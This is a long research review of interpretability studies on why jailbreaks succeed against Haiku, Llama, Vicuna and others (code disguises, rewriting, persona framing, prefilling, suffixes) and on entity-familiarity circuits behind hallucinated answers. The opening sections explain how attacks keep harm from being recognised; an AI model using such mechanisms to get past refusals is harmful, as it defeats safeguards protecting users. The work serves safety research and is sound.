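Rewriting comes closest to what happened in Haiku, since the harm signal is missing at first and returns strongly once the model is answering. Persona framing doesn't fit the recognition claim at all. With the coding disguise, the harm signal is also missing at first, but it returns more weakly, so there is less reason to expect a late refusal.

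The model complied with rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was present before it replied, which is puzzling. The pattern also looked different in Qwen 2.5 7B, where persona framing and rewriting each left both signals at moderate to high levels. A single score per family evidently leaves out something that affects whether these models refuse.

Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together. On Llama, the success rate of rewriting attacks fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, but that of coding disguises fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. They suggest that the harmfulness signal in the disguised requests was too weak for the training to use. That is plausible, but ordinary refusal training on the same data produced an even larger gap, with success rates of 4.7% for rewriting attacks and 45.5% for coding disguises. Coding disguises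 therefore seem to be a distinct problem whichever method a developer uses.

Other studies support the claim that some jailbreaks work by keeping the model from recognizing a request as harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in many languages, which it identified as a key reason translating a request can get past refusal.

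### The same attack can work differently in different models

In *JailbreakScope* (2026), a USENIX Security paper, He, Wang and colleagues studied seven attack methods on five models. They trained probes to tell plain harmful prompts from safe ones. In Llama-2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer onward. They then ran the probes on jailbreak prompts.

In that model, requests hidden in code or nested fiction looked safe to a probe through the last layer. Requests rewritten by another model or an evolutionary search looked safe in early layers but harmful by the end. The probe could detect the harm in these rewritten requests before the model wrote anything, so late recognition can't explain the failure. He and colleagues caution that a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

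They also looked for the parts of each model that most directly promote words of refusal or agreement. In Llama-2 7B, one attention head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The table shows each head's activity relative to its normal level, which is set to 1 and measured on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head and on safe prompts for the agreement head. Vicuna 7B is a version of Llama fine-tuned by other developers.

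| Family | Agreement head, Llama-2 7B | Refusal head, Llama-2 7B | Refusal head, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Disguise as code | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, but their measurements don't show suppression in every case. In Llama-2 7B, suffixes and rewriting left the refusal head fully active and activated the agreement head too. Disguising a request as code roughly halved the refusal head's activity in Llama-2 but did not change it in Vicuna. These measurements cover single heads, and other components may behave differently, but the family of an attack was not enough to predict its effect inside a closely related model.

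If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a probe trained to predict the success of some should work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a BlackboxNLP workshop paper. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran them on five open models. The paper reports a total of 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. Their probes used activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning they added up weighted activations, and others were small neural networks that could respond to combinations of activations.

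On attack methods seen in training, the best probes were right over 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. The highest averages were on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety tuning, and no probe averaged more than 64% on any other model. Non-linear probes did not clearly outperform linear ones.

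Even these figures may overstate how well the probes work. Each test on an omitted method appears to include every attempt with that method, successful or not. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked only 14% of the time. If the tests were unbalanced in this way, always predicting failure would have been correct at least 86% of the time, while the probes averaged between 55% and 64%.

Non-linear probes were much better at guiding interventions. Across the five models, compliance with plain harmful requests averaged 21.0%. Altering activations with the best non-linear probes raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, whereas linear probes moved it only to 27.8% or 15.2%. As with the bracket-judging models in the first section, successful interventions did not lead to accurate forecasts. Kirch and colleagues take the poor transfer as evidence that different attacks exploit different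 features, but they acknowledge that there might be a shared feature their probes couldn't find.

### An attribution graph of a jailbreak with nothing to decode

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution graphs to a very different jailbreak. Its system builds graphs from a model's own neurons, groups neurons that respond to the same words and affect the output in similar ways, and uses language models to label each group. This automates the grouping and labelling that researchers did by hand for Haiku.

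The jailbreak leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about medication. The user describes an everyday problem and doesn't ask for anything forbidden, so the harm is in the answer. Earlier research had tried 150 rewordings of the prompt, which succeeded between 0% and 88.5% of the time. Arora and colleagues traced these variants at the last token before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched each group off, or doubled its activity, on the original prompt and checked 50 replies each time.

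| Group | Success with group off | Success with activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "pills", labelled as redirecting to safety | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to a complaint about earlier advice | 12% | 90% |
| Labelled as deflecting for medication safety | 0% | 38% |

Without any intervention, the jailbreak succeeded 28% of the time. The first two groups behaved as their labels suggest, and together they point to a conflict between a cue for caution and the user's complaint. This conflict was present before the reply began, and nothing in the Haiku trace would have led a developer to look for it.

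The third group's automatic label was misleading. Switching the group off made the harmful advice disappear, but if it really deflected unsafe questions, harmful advice should have become more common. The group's influence also tended to be stronger in rewordings where the jailbreak succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.57), so relying on either the label or the correlation would have led to the wrong prediction.

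The first two groups correlated more strongly with success across the rewordings (−0.70 and 0.71), which suggests that the graph might help predict which changes of wording matter. But the researchers formed the groups using the same rewordings and already knew how often each one worked, so they were not predicting results for new prompts.

### Which jailbreaks could the Haiku trace have anticipated?

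The momentum explanation would have led a developer to expect prefilling attacks to work, along with other attacks that try to make the reply open agreeably, such as optimised suffixes. This is a success for the explanation, but the graph adds little to it, because Qi and colleagues had reached the same expectation nine months earlier by comparing output probabilities. Their method also showed how far into a reply the protection lasted.

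The recognition claim is more useful for jailbreaks that disguise the request. It implies that a request may get through if the model has to decode it, or reads it in a form that makes harm harder to identify. Coding tasks, translation into less well-covered languages and some innocent-sounding rewrites fit this description. The trace would be a poor guide to what happens next. It would lead us to expect a refusal soon after the harm becomes explicit, but coding disguises seem to leave the harm signal weaker even then.

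It would not have predicted persona framing, or persuasion that leaves the harm signal intact, because in those cases the model detects the harm before it answers. It also would not have predicted the medication jailbreak.

Even when the trace covers a family of jailbreaks, it doesn't show which prompts will work. Kwon tried a weaker opening that left 41 of 70 harmful prompts refused, and used the strength of the harm signal to predict which would be refused. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.72, which is better than guessing but far from reliable, and the prediction required running the model on every prompt first.

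## How can recognising a name make a model invent an answer?

The jailbreak worked because Haiku refused too late. In the other failure that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the invented Karpathy citation, Haiku didn't decline to answer at all, though it should have. They propose that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this weakened the features that would otherwise have made it say it didn't know.

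The link between recognising a name and declining to answer came from earlier work on smaller models, which covered far more names.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that track whether a model knows about a person or thing. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. They studied Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

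The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. The labels are rough because a model can guess a city's country without knowing the city, or know a name but miss the few facts it was asked for.

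For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s_t = f_t^{\text{known}} - f_t^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_t$ is the share of names of type $t$ (such as players) on which the feature is active. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that distinguished known from unknown names only for cities would rank low. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

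In Gemma 2 2B, the feature that best detected known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and the one that best detected unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan". The two features also distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. On songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active 53% of the time and the known-entity feature 6%. The features therefore help distinguish known from unknown entities, but neither was active on many of the new songs.

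The researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the model's activations made it decline almost every question, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline much less often than usual. Adding the known-entity feature's direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

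The effects were weaker in the other two models. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals. This is a problem for the explanation of the Karpathy case, which depends on a feature for familiar names making a model answer when it would otherwise decline.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base version of Gemma, before Google trained it as an assistant, yet those features affected whether the chat version declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that assistant training used a recognition mechanism the base model already had.

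Recognition also seems to affect whether a model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads in the later layers copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two such heads in Gemma 2 2B retrieved words like "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention to unknown names. Results were less consistent in the 9B model, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in one of ten comparisons, and the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

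### Why Haiku declines by default

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to look for a similar mechanism in Haiku and see how such features connect to the output. Their first prompt was about Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". This is a sensible continuation, because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked Haiku, as a user would, which sport he plays, it answered with an apology and an explanation that it had no definitive record of him.

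In the graph for the first token of that apology, features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features appear to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active in any user-assistant conversation. Unknown-name features activate them further. The unknown-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because they respond to the separate tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names.

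If Haiku declines by default, something has to cancel that default before it can answer. Haiku answered "Basketball" to the second prompt, a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Its "can't answer" features were weaker than they had been for Batkin, or inactive. In the graph, features for Michael Jordan fed into known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

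On this account, Haiku declines unless it detects that a name is familiar, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is unfamiliar. This default is cautious, but wrongly recognising a name can stop Haiku from declining.

### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The other two prompts each asked Haiku to name one paper by a particular researcher. For Josh Batson, who helped carry out the study, Haiku said it could not confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the assistant features and two unknown-name features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active.

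When asked for a paper by Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Lindsey and colleagues call this a reasonable guess, because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field. They wanted to know why Haiku guessed at all, and found that several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features inhibited both the unknown-name and the "can't answer" features.

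The researchers tested this account by changing features on all four prompts:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise known-answer and known-entity features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Raise known-answer features | Haiku invents an answer, with a stronger effect at higher strengths |
| Karpathy's paper | Lower known-answer and known-entity features substantially | "Can't answer" features rise, and Haiku eventually declines |
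| Jordan's sport | Lower known-answer features | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise unknown-name features | Haiku does not decline |

The first three results support the explanation well. The same group of features can make Haiku hallucinate where it would have declined to answer, and stop it where it would have hallucinated. The researchers also found these features on a question about basketball and then saw them at work on questions about academic papers, which suggests that they represent something more general than sport.

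A feature that represents knowing the answer should not be active when Haiku lacks that answer, and it is not clear why these features were. Anthropic's public summary describes this as a misfire. The label may instead be slightly wrong, and these features may respond to familiar subjects whether or not the model has the particular fact. In that case they worked as usual, and we should expect the same failure for many other familiar names.

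According to the summary, such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is different, because Haiku apparently had information about his field and used it to choose a plausible paper. It lacked one specific fact about him, but even that is inferred from a single wrong answer. Haiku might have been able to name a real paper of his if asked differently.

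### How partial recognition can tip the balance

The known-entity features were only weakly active for Karpathy, so it may seem surprising that they could change the outcome. A small sum with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let $k$ be the combined activation of the known-entity and known-answer features, $u$ the activation of the unknown-name features and $c$ the activation of the "can't answer" features:

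$$u = \max(0,\; 2 - k)$$

$$c = \max(0,\; 3 + u - k)$$

The 3 is the default input in any conversation, and the 2 is the default input for any name. Suppose the features for the topic promote giving an answer with a strength of 2, so the model declines only if $c$ is greater than 2.

| Name | $k$ | $u$ | $c$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Declines |
| Karpathy | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Answers |
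| Jordan | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Karpathy's $k$ is only 40% of Jordan's, but it reduces $c$ from 5.0 to 1.8. Recognition lowers $c$ twice, because the known features inhibit the "can't answer" features directly and also inhibit the unknown-name features that support them. The model answers when $k$ is above 1.5, so lowering Karpathy's $k$ from 1.6 to 1.0 raises $c$ to 3.0 and makes the model decline.

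Nothing in the sum represents whether the model has information about the paper. A familiar name is enough to allow an answer, and the model then has to produce one from whatever it associates with the name. A result from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, is compatible with this. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for a feature specific to invented answers, did not find a concentrated one, and concluded that hallucination looks like the ordinary process of answering, but with a fact missing.

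The sum may also explain the odd result at the bottom of the intervention table. Suppose a researcher sets the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt to 2.0, their full strength for Batson. Then $c$ is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is still below 2, so the model still answers. The result is therefore consistent with the circuit if the inhibition from known-answer features is strong enough. But the numbers in the sum are invented, and Lindsey and colleagues did not expect this result.

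They were more concerned that interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. If the Karpathy prompt had been near a tipping point, as in the sum, a small reduction in the known-entity features should have made Haiku decline, but it took a substantial one. The researchers concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

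The same doubt applies to the earlier work on Gemma, where Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the activations. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated that experiment and then tried more realistic values. On 400 questions about unknown names, the original method raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate from 33% to 79%.

They then set the unknown-entity feature to a fixed value on the last token of the name only, using 400 new questions:

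| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| High but natural | 38.5% |
| As high as in the original experiment | 49.0% |

The natural value, near the top of the range the feature reaches by itself, made no clear difference. The highest value was almost four times the largest that Che and Li observed on unmodified prompts.

They also paired questions about known names with questions about unknown ones and swapped the features' natural values between them. Gemma declined questions about unknown names about 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the question about the known name reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly distinguishable from zero.

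So these two features can control whether Gemma declines, but they seem to carry little of the information that normally decides it. Che and Li found much larger effects when they swapped a broader direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value from unknown names reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. Familiarity probably matters in both models, though it is spread across more than one feature and works differently in each.

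No one has run this test on Haiku's features. The researchers who studied Haiku changed groups of features, which may capture more of the mechanism than a single feature does. But they had to make strong changes, so it is unclear whether ordinary variation in those groups determines when Haiku answers.

A feature can also reliably indicate an unfamiliar name without influencing refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and on none about real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer. Haiku's unknown-name features might be partly like this, which would be a less favourable explanation of the Jordan result than the one in the sum.

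In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, about Polish athletes while pushing its activations along a familiarity direction. Pushing them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them instead. This looks very much like the proposed cause of the Karpathy error. However, Brzezinka applied the push throughout the reply and tested it on the same athletes used to find the direction. Brzezinka also acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal affects whether it declines.

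A small informal attempt to reproduce the Batkin result used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the public circuit-tracing library. In this model, 4,697 features were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Batkin. Boosting these features on the Batkin sentence to twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6% and the output stopped making sense.

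This is weak evidence for the circuit in Haiku. A base model doesn't decline to answer by default, so the experiment could not show that recognising a name switches off such a default. The boosted features probably also included some that represent basketball itself. If so, boosting them linked Batkin to basketball directly, as well as making the name seem familiar to the model. And removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, roughly as much as removing the same number of random features.

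### Two forecasts

Despite these doubts, the account yields predictions about prompts that nobody has traced. A model should tend to invent an answer if it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants, and it should decline if it doesn't recognise the name.

The first forecast is the more interesting one because it goes against a natural guess. Most people would expect a model to make more things up about obscure people than about famous ones, and in total it may well do so, since there is much more about obscure people that it doesn't know. The forecast concerns only the questions whose answers the model lacks:

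$$P(\text{invents} \mid \text{familiar name, unknown fact}) > P(\text{invents} \mid \text{unfamiliar name, unknown fact})$$

A fair test therefore has to show separately that the model recognises the name and that it doesn't know the fact. Counting all wrong answers is not enough, because a model that knows more about famous people will also be right about them more often. The researcher also cannot count a name as recognised just because the model answered, since that would make the forecast true by definition.

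Haiku's graphs were not strictly necessary for either forecast, because someone who had read Ferrando and colleagues in 2024 could have made both from the experiments on Gemma. The graphs added the finding that Haiku declines to answer by default, and only one natural example of the failure.

The first forecast might also fail if a model has a signal that a particular fact is missing, separate from its recognition of the name. In an older model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. On questions that the model went on to answer, the feature's activation just before the reply separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73. If a signal like this also fed the "can't answer" features, a model could recognise Karpathy and still decline to name his paper. In Haiku, any such signal was evidently too weak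 to make the model decline.

The second forecast is based on Haiku's default, so it can hold only for models that have learned to decline. Brzezinka found that the largest models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, also carry information about whether a name is real, but none declined once in 1,600 answers. Kazei saw refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, but all 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model never declined an obscure question about earlier facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong.

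Even in Haiku, familiarity is only one of the things that affect whether the model declines to answer. In an experiment described in a preliminary note, Anthropic told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, although it gave the correct answer, 3√3, without that instruction. In the graph, features for role-playing as a child promoted "I don't know", with help from a feature for problems that are hard to solve. The question contained no name, so a forecast based only on name recognition would have missed this refusal.

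## Do models invent more facts about names they recognise?

The account of the Karpathy error predicts that when a model lacks a fact, it is more likely to invent one if it recognises the name. No published study appears to have tested this directly on a chat model. The closest large experiment found that models make fewer errors overall about well-known people than about obscure ones, but that more of those errors are very hard to detect.

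### Two kinds of wrong answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave 12,293 unfinished sentences about people in Wikidata to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each sentence called for the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of [person] is". The researchers checked the answers against Wikidata and sorted the wrong ones by how much each depended on the person's name.

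To measure this, they ran the model again with attention to the name blocked. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before ($P$) and after ($Q$) the change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, meaning that they relied on something the model had learned about the person. Errors below that average counted as unassociated.

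For example, a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is an associated error. If it has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is unassociated, because it might have given the same answer for almost anyone.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's totals were similar. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table compares LLaMA's answers for the lowest and highest groups, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

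| | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| All errors | 95% | 48% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

Popularity halved the total number of errors and changed the mix of error types. Associated errors were 14 times as common for the most popular people as for the least popular, although most errors about the most popular people were still unassociated.

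The exact split depends on the cut-off, which is an average over correct answers. This cut-off is strict, since some correct answers also fall below it. A lower cut-off would have classed more errors as associated.

These results are about recall, not refusal. Both models were base models completing sentences, so they had not been trained to decline, and the experiment can't show whether recognising a name switches off a "can't answer" default like Haiku's.

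### Why errors about familiar people are hard to detect

Cheang and colleagues next tested whether various signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained a probe for the first three signals in the table. The scores are AUROCs for LLaMA, measured on 200 errors and 200 correct answers at a time.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
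| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

No signal did well on associated errors, and the last two were no better than guessing. Sampling five answers to each question and checking whether they agreed also worked less well on associated errors (AUROC 0.62) than on unassociated ones (0.84).

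This is probably because the model produces associated errors in the same way as correct answers. Earlier research described three steps in recalling a fact: early layers gather information about the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later layers pick out an answer. When Cheang and colleagues disrupted the activations at the name or at the last token, associated errors changed in much the same way as correct answers, while unassociated errors changed far less.

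This also affects which errors a probe can detect. At layer 25, the activations for unassociated errors still resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. The activations for unassociated errors contain little information about the particular person, so these errors form a cluster that a probe can find. Associated errors are as varied as correct answers and overlap with them. The model has a strong link between "Obama" and "Chicago" whether "Chicago" is the right answer or an associated error, and the answer is wrong only when the question asks about something else.

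The high scores for unassociated errors are also less impressive than they look, because a count of page views, which requires no access to the model, scored 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. These errors mostly concern obscure people, so much of what the probes detected may have been obscurity.

A model's confidence can be misleading for a similar reason. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six chat models who directed a film or performed a song. Among wrong answers, the models tended to be more confident when the answer and the film or song appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. After allowing for how well known the answer and the film or song were separately, the correlation for ChatGPT was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, and for the other five models it was between 0.14 and 0.46. The correlation disappeared in a third set of questions, about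 basketball players' birthplaces, where players and cities rarely appeared together.

Ni and colleagues also say that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, or more closely linked to the subject, but their figures on popularity are mixed. When ChatGPT named the wrong city for a player, it usually chose a better-known one. When it named the wrong director, its choice typically had Wikipedia pages in 5 languages, while the real director had pages in 21. Among its errors about familiar subjects, a model is most confident in those that follow a strong association.

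### Training a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and another on 1,000 associated errors. Both also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which they were supposed to keep giving. When tested on new questions of the kind each had been trained to refuse, the version trained on unassociated errors refused 82%, while the version trained on associated errors refused only 33%.

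The first version is more relevant to the forecast because it did learn to decline. It refused only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of the questions that LLaMA had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

The experiment comes closest to supporting the forecast in its results on questions LLaMA had got wrong. The retrained model still answered about 72% of those where the error had relied on the person's name and about 18% of those where it had not. We would expect this pattern if training teaches a model to decline when it finds little information about a name rather than when a particular fact is missing.

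But the researchers trained this version only on unassociated errors, so the result partly follows from the training setup. They also sorted the questions by how much the answer depended on the name, which is related to recognition but not identical to it. Nobody has shown that Haiku's assistant training used a similar mix of examples.

### Wrong answers about facts the model knows

The forecast is about facts a model hasn't learned, so a test has to exclude wrong answers about facts it has learned. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) show in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that such answers are common. They asked three open models each trivia question six times. They treated a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as known if it gave the right answer all six times. They then asked about the known facts again with a different prompt.

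They tried four kinds of prompt. One told the model to be entirely factual, one added a request written in the voice of a fictional person, one described a weak student attempting a hard test, and one began with three wrong answers to other questions. Depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, between 4% and 24% of the known answers became wrong. The prompt with earlier wrong answers usually caused the most errors, but even with the instruction to be factual, 4% to 12% of the known answers became wrong. Given that instruction, Gemma 2 9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", although it had previously answered "pentahedron" every time.

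The two kinds of error also responded differently when Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about known facts, but at most about 3% of the errors about unknown ones, because it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

Repeating the question this way would be a simple way to check whether Haiku really couldn't name one of Karpathy's papers. But Simhi and colleagues left out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, and many questions about moderately familiar people probably belong to that group.

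Newer models also make errors about facts they can state. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in a way that fitted two similar people, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which person it was. Across eight settings of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The researchers also asked two separate questions about the deciding facts. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, but in 61% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly.

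Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models simply tended to choose the more famous scientist, but the models made fewer errors when the wrong choice was the more famous person. For Claude in the same setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings. The researchers suggest that the errors come from links between a person and a particular award, institution or field, not from a general preference for famous names. This fits the idea of an associated error, but the models had to choose one of two names, so the experiment doesn't show when they would have declined to answer.

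### Can a model tell that one fact is missing?

Recognising a name would do less harm if the model also had a signal that a particular fact was missing. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a signal using facts about football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B could recall some of the tested facts but not others. Ferrando and colleagues labelled each name as a whole "known" or "unknown", which hides these cases. The Karpathy error appears to be one of them.

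Probes trained on the model's activations just before the answer predicted whether it would be able to recall the fact, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Taken at face value, this means the model carries information about individual facts before it answers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that. First, a fact counted as known if most of the tokens in the correct answer were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model can meet the first threshold and still be far from giving the right answer, and leaving out the cases in between makes the task easier. Second, the score combines names for which only some facts counted as known with names for which all or none did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting familiar names, without detecting which facts about them were missing.

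A further test by Tamoyan and colleagues suggests that this may be a real problem. When they put three other facts about the same subject before the question, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.77, and accuracy fell from 82% to 65%. Adding three facts about different subjects lowered the AUROC only to 0.85. They think the extra text probably dilutes the signal. Another possibility is that the probe relied partly on familiarity, and the added facts about the same subject made every subject look familiar.

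Even a reliable signal would prevent an invented answer only if it affected whether the model declined to answer. Tamoyan and colleagues did not test whether it does, and they say they don't know which parts of the model produce or use the signal.

### The nearest tests on chat models

Chat models often decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people and things, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined about half the questions. The benchmark also shows how much declining affects hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the subject correctly 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. So of the questions each model did not get right, Llama hallucinated on 49% and Gemma on 96%. The forecast is about a similar ratio, but testing it would require calculating this ratio separately for familiar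 and unfamiliar names.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, compared popular and obscure subjects. They asked three models to list every fact they knew about a subject, or return an empty list if they didn't know it, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. As subjects became more popular, the share of statements that these sources supported fell from 69% to 62% for GPT-5.4, rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 and stayed roughly level for Llama 4 Scout.

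GPT-5.4's result is in the forecast direction, but there is a simpler explanation. The model was prompted to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that tries to reach 100 facts will probably include weaker ones. An unsupported statement may also be true, because the researchers collected only a limited set of pages about each subject.

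GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the cause was caution about people from safety training, rather than a lack of information about them. If so, a test that uses people may partly measure that caution.

The Karpathy error was a false citation, a type of error that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that four large collections would contain about 147,000 invented ones from 2025. When names on invented references matched real researchers, those researchers had 58% more citations and 69% more publications than researchers named on comparable real references. But names on invented references were also 22% less likely to match any real researcher.

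This shows that prominent people receive a disproportionate share of false credit, but it doesn't show that recognising their names causes the error. People who want references usually ask about a topic, so the model supplies the names, and it is likely to supply names that appeared often in training. The data also contain no refusals, and people may be less likely to check a reference with a familiar name.

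Some cases look much like Haiku's mistake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a published reference that had a real title and venue but credited the work to prominent computing education researchers who had not written it. In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a model almost perfectly reproduced the author list of a paper with more than 19,000 citations, but changed the title, year and journal details.

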